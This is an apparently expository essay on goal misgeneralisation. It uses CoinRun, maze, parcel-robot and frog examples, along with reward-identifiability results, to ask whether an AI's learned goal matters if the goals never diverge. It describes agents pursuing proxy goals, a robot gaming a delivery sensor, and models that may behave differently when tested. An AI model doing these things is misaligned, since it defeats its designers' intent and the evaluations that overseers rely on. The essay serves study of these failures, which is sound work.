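# Does It Matter Which Goal an AI Learned If the Candidate Goals Never Come Apart?

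## Two goals that training cannot tell apart

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which an AI system, trained on correct feedback, meets new situations and competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It can happen because feedback often fits more than one goal. Suppose two features always occur together during training, and the designers care about only one of them. A system that tracks the other feature gets the same feedback as one that tracks the intended feature. People have discussed the problem informally since at least 2016, and the first experiments devoted to it followed some years later. Those experiments show what happens when the two features later stop occurring together, but not whether it matters which goal the system learned if the features always occur together.

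### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case is CoinRun, a simple platform video game similar to *Sonic*. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test whether a program trained on some levels could play others it had never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the coin is at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some moving, that kill the character on contact. A generator produces each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

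Programs learn to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning. The program acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions based on what the program observes. In CoinRun, the program observes the pixels on the screen.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 such levels. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. After 200 million steps of play, the agents reliably reached the end. The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable spot instead. The agents still dodged enemies and ran to the right-hand end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

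The agent did pick up some coins, because it ran into them on its way through the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so the coins it had been getting were accidents. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiment missed the coin a little less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, which suggests that they mostly ignored the coin but were still slightly influenced by it.

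In this example, the intended goal, which is what the designers want the system to pursue, is reaching the coin. Running to the right-hand end is a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended one in all or nearly all training situations. Moving the coin produced a distribution shift, a difference between training and deployment in what situations occur or how often. Deployment is the use of the system after training, and it includes every situation that the system's own actions lead to.

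Here, as in Shah and colleagues' work, a system has a goal when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that task. A system's learned concept is the internal representation, if there is one, of what counts as success and that guides its choices.

On every training level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that heads for the right-hand end collect the same 10 points, so the reward doesn't explain why the agent learned to run right. The explanation is inductive bias, a training method's tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Running right was apparently easier to learn. More levels of the same sort would not have helped, because the 100,000 levels differed in layout and difficulty but all had the coin at the end.

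### When a level separates two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this picture into a definition. Their unit is the level, θ: one concrete version of the environment, with its walls and objects in particular places. A policy π has an expected return in that level, which is the total reward it collects on average, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ a little below 1. Write R for the reward function that expresses the intended goal and P for the one that expresses the proxy. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

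$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{P}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In words, every policy that does as well as possible by the proxy also does as well as possible by the intended goal.

The running example is a mouse in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. Under the intended goal, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. Under the proxy goal, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top-left corner. When the cheese is in that corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner. A mouse that starts ten steps away and takes this path receives γ to the ninth power under either goal, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, that is about 0.91. A mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner always receives the best possible reward, so training in this level gives it no reason to change.

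If the cheese is somewhere else that the mouse can reach, a policy that runs to the corner and stays there until time runs out is optimal for the proxy but earns nothing under the intended goal. This makes the level *distinguishing*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable intended return by more than C. With the cheese ten steps away, as before, the shortfall is the entire achievable return of 0.91.

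The word "some" matters in that definition. Suppose walls seal off the corner but the mouse can still reach the cheese. Every policy then earns zero by the proxy, so all policies tie for best, whether they fetch the cheese or avoid it. The level counts as distinguishing because it can penalise a policy that avoids the cheese, though a particular mouse seeking the corner might happen to reach the cheese and escape the penalty.

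The definition is also one-sided. It requires the best policies for the proxy to be good by the intended goal, but not the reverse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose this on purpose, because they want to know whether training in a level ever discourages pursuing the proxy at the intended goal's expense. Suppose the cheese is sealed off instead, away from an open corner. All policies then score zero by the intended goal, but running to the corner beats sitting still by the proxy. The two goals disagree about sitting still, yet the reward is the same whatever the mouse does, so training cannot push it away from the corner and the level is non-distinguishing.

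Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a symmetric definition, under which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best policies under every training distribution. Sealing off the cheese would remove that ambiguity. For some purposes this is the better result, because an onlooker who sees a capable mouse sit still learns that it is not after the corner. The lopsided definition therefore suits questions about what a system can learn from the reward, while the symmetric one suits questions about what an observer can learn from the system's behaviour. In CoinRun as Langosco and colleagues trained it, the two definitions hardly differ.

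A separating case is a situation where two goals rank the available options differently. Distinguishing levels are separating cases that can affect the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of training that falls on distinguishing levels and β for the same share in deployment. They worry most about an α near zero with a β near one. When α is exactly zero, as it was in CoinRun, the goals are strictly confounded, meaning that their defining features always occur together in the data. It is then impossible to tell from the data which goal the system is pursuing.

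### Neighbouring problems

Strict confounding is easy to confuse with a strong correlation that has exceptions. If one training level in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner, the reward does contain a little evidence for the intended goal. But with returns that run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most a thousandth of a point on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that if training stops once a policy is within some tolerance of the best average return, and the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than that tolerance, then a policy that pursues the proxy can be accepted. In their corner maze, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels kept producing corner-seeking mice until about a tenth of the levels were distinguishing, though in CoinRun moving the coin in a far smaller share of levels helped considerably.

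Langosco and colleagues also built a case of imperfect correlation. In their Keys and Chests game, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless to it. A system can therefore learn the wrong goal from a near-perfect correlation, much as it can from a perfect one. But when the correlation is imperfect, a training method can look for the exceptions and give them more weight, which it cannot do if the data contain none.

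Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a wrongly specified reward by means the designers did not want. The CoinRun reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, in both training and testing. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as incorrect when a system games its specification, but only underspecified when a goal misgeneralises. Langosco and colleagues offer a practical test based on the training reward. A system that exploits a bad reward scores high on it while behaving badly, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralised scores low. The test works only once the two goals lead to different behaviour, because until then the agent that runs right gets a perfect score and does nothing wrong.

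Friedl and colleagues give an example with higher stakes than a coin. Suppose developers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The system could fit this data perfectly either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Checking the labels more carefully would not help, because they contain no mistakes.

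Plain incompetence is the last similar failure to distinguish from pursuing the wrong goal. A system in unfamiliar surroundings may stop functioning, which tends to do less damage than pursuing the wrong goal skilfully. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which usually leaves a score of 0 or 1. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and got a large negative score, even though it could see each penalty as it received it.

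Langosco and colleagues formally distinguish the two kinds of failure by comparing two explanations of an agent's movements. One treats the agent as pursuing a goal, and the other treats it as a device with fixed responses to what is in front of it. They define goal misgeneralisation as occurring when the goal explanation fits better but the reward is low. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a grid. A path that led efficiently to the wrong square got a probability of 0.9999 of belonging to a goal-directed agent, and one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route got 0.07. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that their definition never formally specifies what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. An agent that has lost that ability has failed for lack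 of skill, even if it does other things well.

### Which goal training produces

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the system to learn robust skills, because otherwise it memorises sequences of moves and fails in new places. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the new environment. They regard both as weak assumptions, and it is hard to disagree, since most real tasks need varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies.

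But the conditions only make the failure possible. CoinRun would have met both even if every agent had learned to pursue coins. A result from Friedl and colleagues has the same limit. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that performs optimally across the training distributions, and those distributions are ambiguous between two goals that diverge sharply elsewhere, then the method may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma shows only that this can happen, because it treats no optimal agent as more likely than another, whereas actual training methods are much more likely to return some than others.

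Which goal the network learns therefore depends mostly on inductive bias, and also on chance, such as the network's random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to win when they rest on simpler features than the intended goal does, or when they give the learner feedback more often. Their analogy is evolution, which selected humans for their number of descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love. These expectations fall short of a prediction, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that thinking in terms of goal misgeneralisation does not show in advance which goal a training run will produce.

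More recent work has begun to make predictions in toy settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of one particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. This confounds colour with shape, since an agent that seeks red things earns the same reward as one that seeks crosses. They then trained most of the agents on a second object. Afterwards, they put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

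The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two objects an agent would reach more often. Shape guided the agents more than colour did, and a preference from the first round often survived the second. An earlier maze agent from Langosco and colleagues mostly went by colour when the two conflicted, so the preference for shape is not a general rule. More generally, the whole training history influences which of several well-fitting goals a system ends up with, and this influence has enough structure for researchers to model it.

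### If nobody moves the coin

The CoinRun experiment is old, and its agent was a small network playing a toy game. One training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. But the experiment is still used as an illustration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses it to explain how an AI system can come to behave in ways that conflict with its developers' intentions. Alongside it, the report describes a case of faulty feedback, in which human ratings made AI systems better at convincing the raters without making their answers more accurate.

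Accounts of what the agent learned differ slightly. Bengio and colleagues say it learned to go to the coin's original location, Shah and colleagues to the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues to the right. These candidate proxies all produce the same behavior on the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment, with an end wall that the agent could pass through, to determine whether it had learned to move right or to go to the wall.

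In every version of the story, someone moves the coin. Cobbe and colleagues, who made the game, always left it at the far right. They drew their test levels from the same distribution as their training levels, and they counted near-optimal play on unseen levels as good generalisation. An agent whose only goal was to run right could have earned a top score on that benchmark. It would have deserved that score on those levels, since it would have collected every coin that an ideal coin-seeker would.

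Two goals that lead to the same behavior in training can lead to different behavior in deployment even if the designers leave the environment alone, because a system's own actions can create new situations. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where it could also collect shields for protection against monsters. Monsters were present for nearly all of each 25-step training episode, so collecting shields made sense. When the researchers let episodes run to 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, which left it with fewer apples. Nobody had changed the rules or moved anything, and the agent had separated the two goals itself by destroying the monsters.

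Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end of every level the agent will ever play, and no designer, accident, change in the world, or action by the agent ever separates the two goals. Does it still matter whether the agent learned to seek the coin or to run right?

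## The argument that it makes no difference

A natural answer is that it cannot matter: on such levels, seeking the coin and running right come to the same thing, and the designers have nothing to worry about. The reasoning applies to any intended goal and any proxy for it:

1. In every situation that arises in deployment, the two goals rank the available options alike.
2. If so, a system pursuing one goal behaves like a system pursuing the other.
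3. Identical behaviour has identical consequences for safety.

Therefore it does not matter for safety which goal the system learned.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. One objection to premise 3 is that engineers may later retrain or modify the system, and a hidden difference could affect the result. Premise 2 needs the qualification "other things being equal", because systems with the same goal can still act differently if their beliefs, abilities or ways of breaking ties differ. It also assumes that neither system acts on a belief that the goals will someday require different actions. But the argument depends most on premise 1, especially the word "every".

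### Goals that differ only on paper

Some pairs of goals are one goal written in two ways. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the modern approach treats the preferences as basic and constructs the numbers to fit them, so more than one set of numbers can fit. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the usual rule that multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant produces a function that represents the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, and both measure temperature.

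Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this means for reward functions. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent and tries to infer what reward it is maximising. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same set of states, whatever the actions, their effects and the discount factor γ. They prove that a reward R is equivalent to αR + c for any positive α and any constant c. Scaling multiplies every policy's total discounted reward by α, and adding c to every state's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to that total, so the order of the policies stays the same. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states therefore has the same incentives as one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

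The constant has to apply in every state, including any state that follows the end of an episode. If the agent received a large enough bonus at each step until it reached the coin, it would learn to avoid coins. Amin and Singh also prove the converse of their result, that two behaviourally equivalent reward functions on states become identical once both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Rewards that depend on the agent's moves can be changed in more ways without changing the best policy. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is called potential shaping. Over a whole route, every Φ cancels except the one for the starting state, so all routes from the same start gain or lose the same amount. In the cheese maze, the designers could add a small reward for each step towards the cheese and a small penalty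 for each step away. The best policy would still be to take the shortest path to the cheese, even though the goal looks new. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 for agents that choose noisily, taking better options more often but not always. If two rewards for states and actions produce the same choice probabilities in a fixed environment, they differ only by potential shaping.

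A general test comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be what the available data reveal about a reward function R, and let g(R) be whatever somebody wants to compute from it. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that purpose if, for all pairs of reward functions,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

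In words, any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same answer to the question of interest. For the coin, let f return the best behaviour on the training levels and g the best behaviour in deployment. The rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end have the same f, and the argument needs them to have the same g too. Skalse and colleagues found that, for most of the data sources they studied, the ambiguity is harmless in this sense if the only aim is to compute an optimal policy and use it in the same environment.

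Two goals can also differ in substance and still lead to the same choice. In one of Neth's examples, the true value of a state is x + 2y, the proxy counts only y, and limited resources keep x + y at or below 5. If neither quantity can fall below zero, putting everything into y maximises both the proxy and the true value, which reaches 10. But this depends on how much of the resources each quantity uses. If a unit of y used as much as three units of x, the true value would be highest, at 5, with x at 5 and y at zero. A system maximising the proxy would still put everything into y, for a true value of about 3.3.

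Behaviourists about preference would readily accept the argument. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing what people do. On that view, two goals that produce the same behaviour in all circumstances are the same goal. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, which treats mental states as real phenomena, much as physicists treat electrons. But the argument doesn't depend on behaviourism, because a mentalist can hold that two systems have different goals and still agree that the difference never affects a choice.

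### What behaviour leaves open

However, coin-seeking and running right are not the same goal in different units. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability remains however many environments an observer tries. It includes the choice of units and the possibility that the agent gets the same reward everywhere, which would make any behaviour optimal, including what the observer saw. Amin and Singh consider this kind superficial. Experimental unidentifiability remains because the observer has not seen the agent in the right environments.

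Their example is an agent in a grid that always takes a shortest path to a square marked x. It may be that only x gives a reward, or that another square, y, gives a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit every move. If the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's new route can show that y is worth something. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y. From that choice, the observer can learn something about how the two rewards compare.

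An experimenter who could rewire the world could learn the whole reward function, up to a choice of units, from a small number of environments. Amin and Singh's method first pairs off the states. In each state of a pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so its choice reveals which of the two it prefers. Each round eliminates half the candidates for best state, so seven environments are enough to find the best of 100 states. The same procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent, in all the remaining states at once, a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds for each state until the agent is indifferent. Another seven rounds or so locate each reward to within a hundredth of the range, for a total of about twenty environments. Amin and Singh concede that no real experimenter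 has this much control.

The goals of getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are a case of experimental unidentifiability, since moving the coin tells them apart. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem in these terms, by comparing an agent's behaviour across two sets of environments. So when two goals differ by more than units or a potential, it makes little sense to call them equivalent without saying over which environments.

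A defender of the three-premise argument can accept all of this. If only an experiment could reveal the difference, and no one ever runs it, the difference seems to matter no more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Four meanings of "never"

Someone who says that two goals never separate could mean any of these:

- They did not separate in any of the n trials that somebody ran.
- They do not separate in any state that the system's present policy visits.
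- They do not separate in any state that the system could reach under any policy it could adopt.
- They do not separate in any possible world.

The claims get stronger down the list. Someone with evidence for a weaker claim can easily reason as if it supported a stronger one.

### What clean trials establish

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the two goals lead to different behavior in none of them. If the chance of a difference in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p. After 300 trials with no difference, this upper limit is about 1% per trial. It is an upper limit rather than an estimate because, if the true rate were above 1%, 300 trials would show no difference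 less than one time in twenty.

Drug developers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in any trial participant. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drug safety, warns that not seeing a side effect in trials does not show that the drug never causes it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same statistics to tests in which evaluators try to make AI models produce harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A service that answered a million similar prompts could therefore produce more than 5,000 harmful outputs without contradicting the test.

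A clean run of 520 prompts is still evidence. If one prompt in 100 led to harm, the chance of such a run would be only 0.5%, so testers can be fairly sure that harm is rarer than that. But if the rate were one in 1,000, the run would be clean 59.4% of the time. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of a clean run below 5% at that rate, and about 300,000 if the rate were one in 100,000. Testers should therefore expect a clean record from a test of any ordinary length, whether the two goals lead to different behavior very rarely or never.

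The rule also assumes independent trials, but test prompts often come in families built from a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If each family has 25 prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 150 independent ones.

A worse problem is that the bound applies only to the distribution the trials came from. Kaur supposes that all the harm occurs in one region of inputs, that the tests almost never sample this region, and that nearly every deployment input falls inside it. The tests then come out clean, but deployment goes badly. Without some assumption that links the two distributions, a clean test puts no limit on the rate of harm in deployment.

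CoinRun comes close to this. Applied to its 100,000 training levels, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.003% on the share of levels with the coin away from the right-hand end. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the moved-coin experiment, their agent missed the coin in about 41% of 50,000 test levels. The bound was correct for the original level generator but didn't apply to the new one. This change was deliberate, but correlations in the real world also break without anyone intending it.

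In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states formally that two hypotheses about a system's goal may predict exactly the same results in a finite test without predicting the same behaviour anywhere else.

### The parcel and the sensor

More trials of the same kind would not necessarily help. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to a door that has a sensor. A robot with the goal its designers intended assigns a value of 10 to a parcel arriving at the door, while a robot with the proxy goal assigns 10 to the sensor reporting a parcel. For either robot, the time and energy needed to carry a parcel to the door subtract 3 from the total. Triggering the sensor without a parcel, perhaps by holding a box lid in front of it, subtracts 1.

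| Option | Value to a parcel-seeker | Value to a sensor-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Trigger the sensor | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

As long as nobody tries the sensor, the two goals look the same. Each delivery is worth 7 under either goal, and each idle hour is worth nothing. An engineer could read years of delivery logs without finding an event worth more under one goal than the other.

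Yet every trip was a separating case. The robot could have triggered the sensor each time, which was the worst of its three options for a parcel-seeker and the best for a sensor-seeker. You could not tell this from the logs because they contain only the outcomes of what the robot did, while Premise 1 is about all the options it had, including those it never took.

A sensor-seeker may keep delivering parcels because it has never discovered what else sets off the sensor. Delivering became its policy because deliveries earned more than idleness in training. If it later drops a box lid in front of the sensor, it discovers an option worth 9 and starts to behave differently from a robot whose goal is delivery. A sensor-seeker that searched for high-scoring options would probably make this discovery sooner. The rule of three is unreliable here because it assumes a fixed chance of separation. A thousand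 trips without a separation put the upper bound at 0.3% per trip, but the discovery could raise the true rate to nearly 100%.

This would not happen if the robot's policy and surroundings stayed the same forever. A robot that only ever visits states where the two goals agree achieves both equally well, and its designers would have no complaint about what it did. But this is true of one policy, and it doesn't establish premise 2, that a sensor-seeker behaves like a parcel-seeker. A sensor-seeker that learned about the box lid would adopt a different policy.

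One reply, which is partly right, is that a good enough sensor-seeker would already have found the trick. Skalse and colleagues asked what an observer can infer from watching an optimal agent that does not visit every reachable state. The reward in unvisited states could be almost anything. The main restriction is that leaving the agent's usual path must not be better than staying on it, or an optimal agent would have left. By this reasoning, a robot that keeps delivering parcels when it could trigger the sensor for a net 9 is not an optimal sensor-seeker. But it could be an imperfect one, since ordinary training does not guarantee optimality.

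A sensor-seeker would also reveal its goal if it occasionally experimented. Skalse and colleagues consider agents that take every available action with some probability, and take better actions exponentially more often. With enough data, an observer could work out such an agent's policy in every state it could reach. With one natural setting of the noise, a sensor-seeker of this kind would trigger the sensor about seven times for every delivery, while a parcel-seeker would make about 3,000 deliveries for every time it triggered the sensor, so a day's logs would be enough to tell which one the robot was. But this inference depends on knowing that the robot chooses in this way and already understands its options, and neither is true of a robot trained into a fixed habit of delivering.

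### Everything within reach

Premise 2 follows much more easily if the goals agree across all the states the system could reach. In Skalse and colleagues' definition, a state is reachable if the agent could get to it from some possible starting point through moves the environment allows, whether or not its present policy would make those moves. If two goals assign the same reward to every move within this set, then every policy earns the same total under both, so the goals rank all policies alike, not just the optimal ones. Two systems with these goals and the same beliefs and abilities would have no reason to choose differently, however much they learned about their options.

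The parcel example fails this test, but the designers could change that by making the sensor harder to trigger. If triggering it carried a penalty of 4, a sensor-seeker would value that option at 6 and prefer to deliver. Both goals would then have the same best option, so the situation would be non-distinguishing, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the word.

This is still weaker than premise 1. Suppose the parcel is missing. A parcel-seeker would rather do nothing than trigger the sensor, but a sensor-seeker would trigger it and gain 6. The goals rank all three options alike only if the penalty for triggering the sensor is more than 10, or if triggering it is impossible. Agreement about the whole ranking would protect the designers even when something goes wrong, while agreement about the best option protects them only as long as that option is available and the robot chooses it.

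Reachability also depends on how the environment works, and a small change can matter even if no new states appear. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One goal gives 10 in either state, while the other gives 20 in A and nothing in B. The action is worth 10 on average under both goals, so a system with either goal would prefer a safe alternative worth 12. If the probability of A rises to 90%, the action is still worth 10 under the first goal but is worth 18 under the second, so only a system with the second goal would choose it over the safe alternative.

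Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose somebody infers a reward function in one environment from data that reveal only the average value of each action. If the odds are different in a second environment, the inferred reward could give any values to the actions whose odds have changed. The result requires that rewards can depend on where a move ends up, as they do in the example. So a claim about everything a system could reach holds only while the environment works as described, and that description has to include the effects of the system's own actions. The apple-collecting agent in the earlier experiment, for example, changed its own circumstances by destroying the monsters.

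The claim is plausible in some settings. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. One works out the best move by considering how the game could continue, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If someone reversed the rules, so that three in a row lost the game, the first program would still play perfectly and the second would play terribly. But under the ordinary rules, no sequence of moves would make them play differently, so it makes no difference which program is running if someone only wants an opponent for that game.

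The two programs do differ in another possible world, where the rules are reversed. Requiring agreement in every possible world would make premise 1 very secure, but the argument would then apply to few pairs of goals. By Amin and Singh's converse result, two rewards for states that have the same optimal policies in every possible environment differ only in their units. Coin-seeking and running right fail this requirement because a level with the coin in the middle is possible, and nearly all pairs of goals that anyone would bother to distinguish fail it too. The interesting version of the argument therefore concerns only the situations the system could reach in the world it will actually occupy.

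### What observation can support

Testers can observe trials and log the states that a policy visits, but they cannot observe that the goals agree across the whole set of reachable states. They need further assumptions to say anything about the states they haven't logged, and even strong ones may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with a medical AI whose goal is known. It chooses between two treatments to maximise good outcomes, and it has correctly learned what each treatment does. One treatment works for 60% of ordinary patients and the other for 40%.

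Now suppose the AI meets patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two causal models fit all the earlier observations equally well. On the first, the treatment that used to be better now works for 80% of these patients and the other treatment for 20%. On the second, the treatment that used to be better works for only 40% and the other for 80%. The AI could have learned either model, so an observer who knew its goal and had unlimited records of its work with ordinary patients still could not predict which treatment it would choose.

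Bellot and colleagues also derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one of the AI's possible decisions in a new setting. The condition is more likely to hold if the values that the new setting imposes were already common in the original data. The medical AI does not meet this condition, so an observer cannot rule out either treatment.

Testers can also search for cases where the two goals would lead to different behavior, instead of waiting for them. In Kaur's analysis, the value of a clean result depends on how much more likely the procedure is to produce a failure in a bad system than in a good one. Suppose testers show the robot how to trigger the sensor and then leave it alone with a parcel. If a sensor-seeker would use the trick 90% of the time and a parcel-seeker 10% of the time, a single refusal cuts the odds that the robot is a sensor-seeker to a ninth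 of what they were. Kaur calculates that one attempt with those success rates gives as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list give about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But the testers have to think of the sensor trick first, and a refusal isn't evidence about other tricks they have overlooked. The result is also worth less if the robot behaves differently when it detects a test.

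So premise 1 supports premise 2 only if "every situation" covers everything the system could reach, or every possible world. Observation directly supports only claims about past trials and the states that the present policy visits. To go beyond those, we need something else, such as knowledge of how the environment works. In tic-tac-toe, the rules provide that knowledge because they determine every position that can occur. For the delivery robot, somebody would have to establish that only a parcel can set off the sensor, or that every other way of setting it off costs more than 10.

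## Whether there is a fact about which goal was learned

The delivery robot was easy to reason about because the example stipulated that one version valued parcels and the other valued sensor readings. Nobody can stipulate the goal of a trained network, and asking which of two goals it learned assumes that it learned one of them. It might have learned neither, or a bit of each, or there might be no fact about which it learned. If there is no such fact, the argument that it makes no difference is right, because there is no difference that could cause harm.

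### Hearts, kidneys and flies

W. V. Quine pointed out in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may be coextensive (apply to exactly the same animals) and still differ in meaning. A system that learned from examples to pick out animals with hearts would get the same feedback if it picked out animals with kidneys. The properties are still different, since a heart pumps blood and kidneys filter it, and some dialysis patients have a heart but no kidneys because surgeons removed them.

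So two goals can be distinct even if their defining features always occur together, but it is harder to say which feature a particular creature or network is tracking. The standard example is a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving objects. In a pond, nearly all such objects are flies or other edible insects, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the brain state that triggers the snap represents flies, but it has seen the pellet correctly if that state represents only small, dark, moving things.

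Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function from the evolution or learning that connected it to a movement. In a pond, the frog's state indicates flies and small dark things about equally well, so its history fits both. Dretske accepted in *Misrepresentation* (1986) that there may be no definite answer about what a state represents in a simple creature with only one way of detecting something. He thought the answer became more definite for creatures that can learn new signs of the same thing, because the signs then change while the thing they indicate stays the same. On this view, there is probably no definite answer about which goal the CoinRun agent learned.

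Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog hunts flies or small dark things. If every small dark thing in the pond is a fly, frogs with either goal eat equally well and leave equally many offspring. The CoinRun reward likewise cannot settle which goal the agent learned. Fodor's own test is which response depends on the other. If flies became large and pale, frogs would stop snapping at them but would still snap at small dark things. If frogs stopped responding to small dark things, they would also stop snapping at ordinary flies. The response to flies depends on the response to small dark things but not the reverse, so Fodor's answer is "small dark thing". The same test on the CoinRun agent gives "right", because the agent still runs right when the coin is elsewhere or invisible, and it collects coins mainly by running right.

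Karen Neander reached the same answer as Fodor about the frog, but for a different reason. *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995) draws on physiologists' explanations of how the frog's visual system works. Those explanations describe a mechanism whose function is to respond to things of a certain size, contrast and motion. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is using this mechanism normally. For a network, Neander's approach would mean finding out which features of the input drive its choices.

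Ruth Millikan disagreed with both of them. She argued in *Biosemantics* (1989) that the content depends on what the rest of the frog needs to benefit from the snap, which is food. For CoinRun, this approach would plausibly give "coin", since the game's code awards points for touching the coin, regardless of where the agent is standing. That is a real fact about how the behaviour came to earn points. But the designers already knew it, and it is a poor basis for predicting what an agent that runs straight past coins will do.

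Fodor's and Neander's approaches are more useful than Millikan's for a question about safety, because they concern what the system will respond to when the features no longer occur together. On Fodor's account, the fact at issue is partly counterfactual, since the frog's state represents small dark things in part because of what the frog would do in ponds that may never exist.

### One agent with two proxies

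The philosophers assume that the frog's state has a single content, but Langosco and colleagues found two candidates inside the same CoinRun agent. They had trained it with an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network, the actor, chooses the moves and another, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. During training, the algorithm uses the critic's estimates to calculate whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected.

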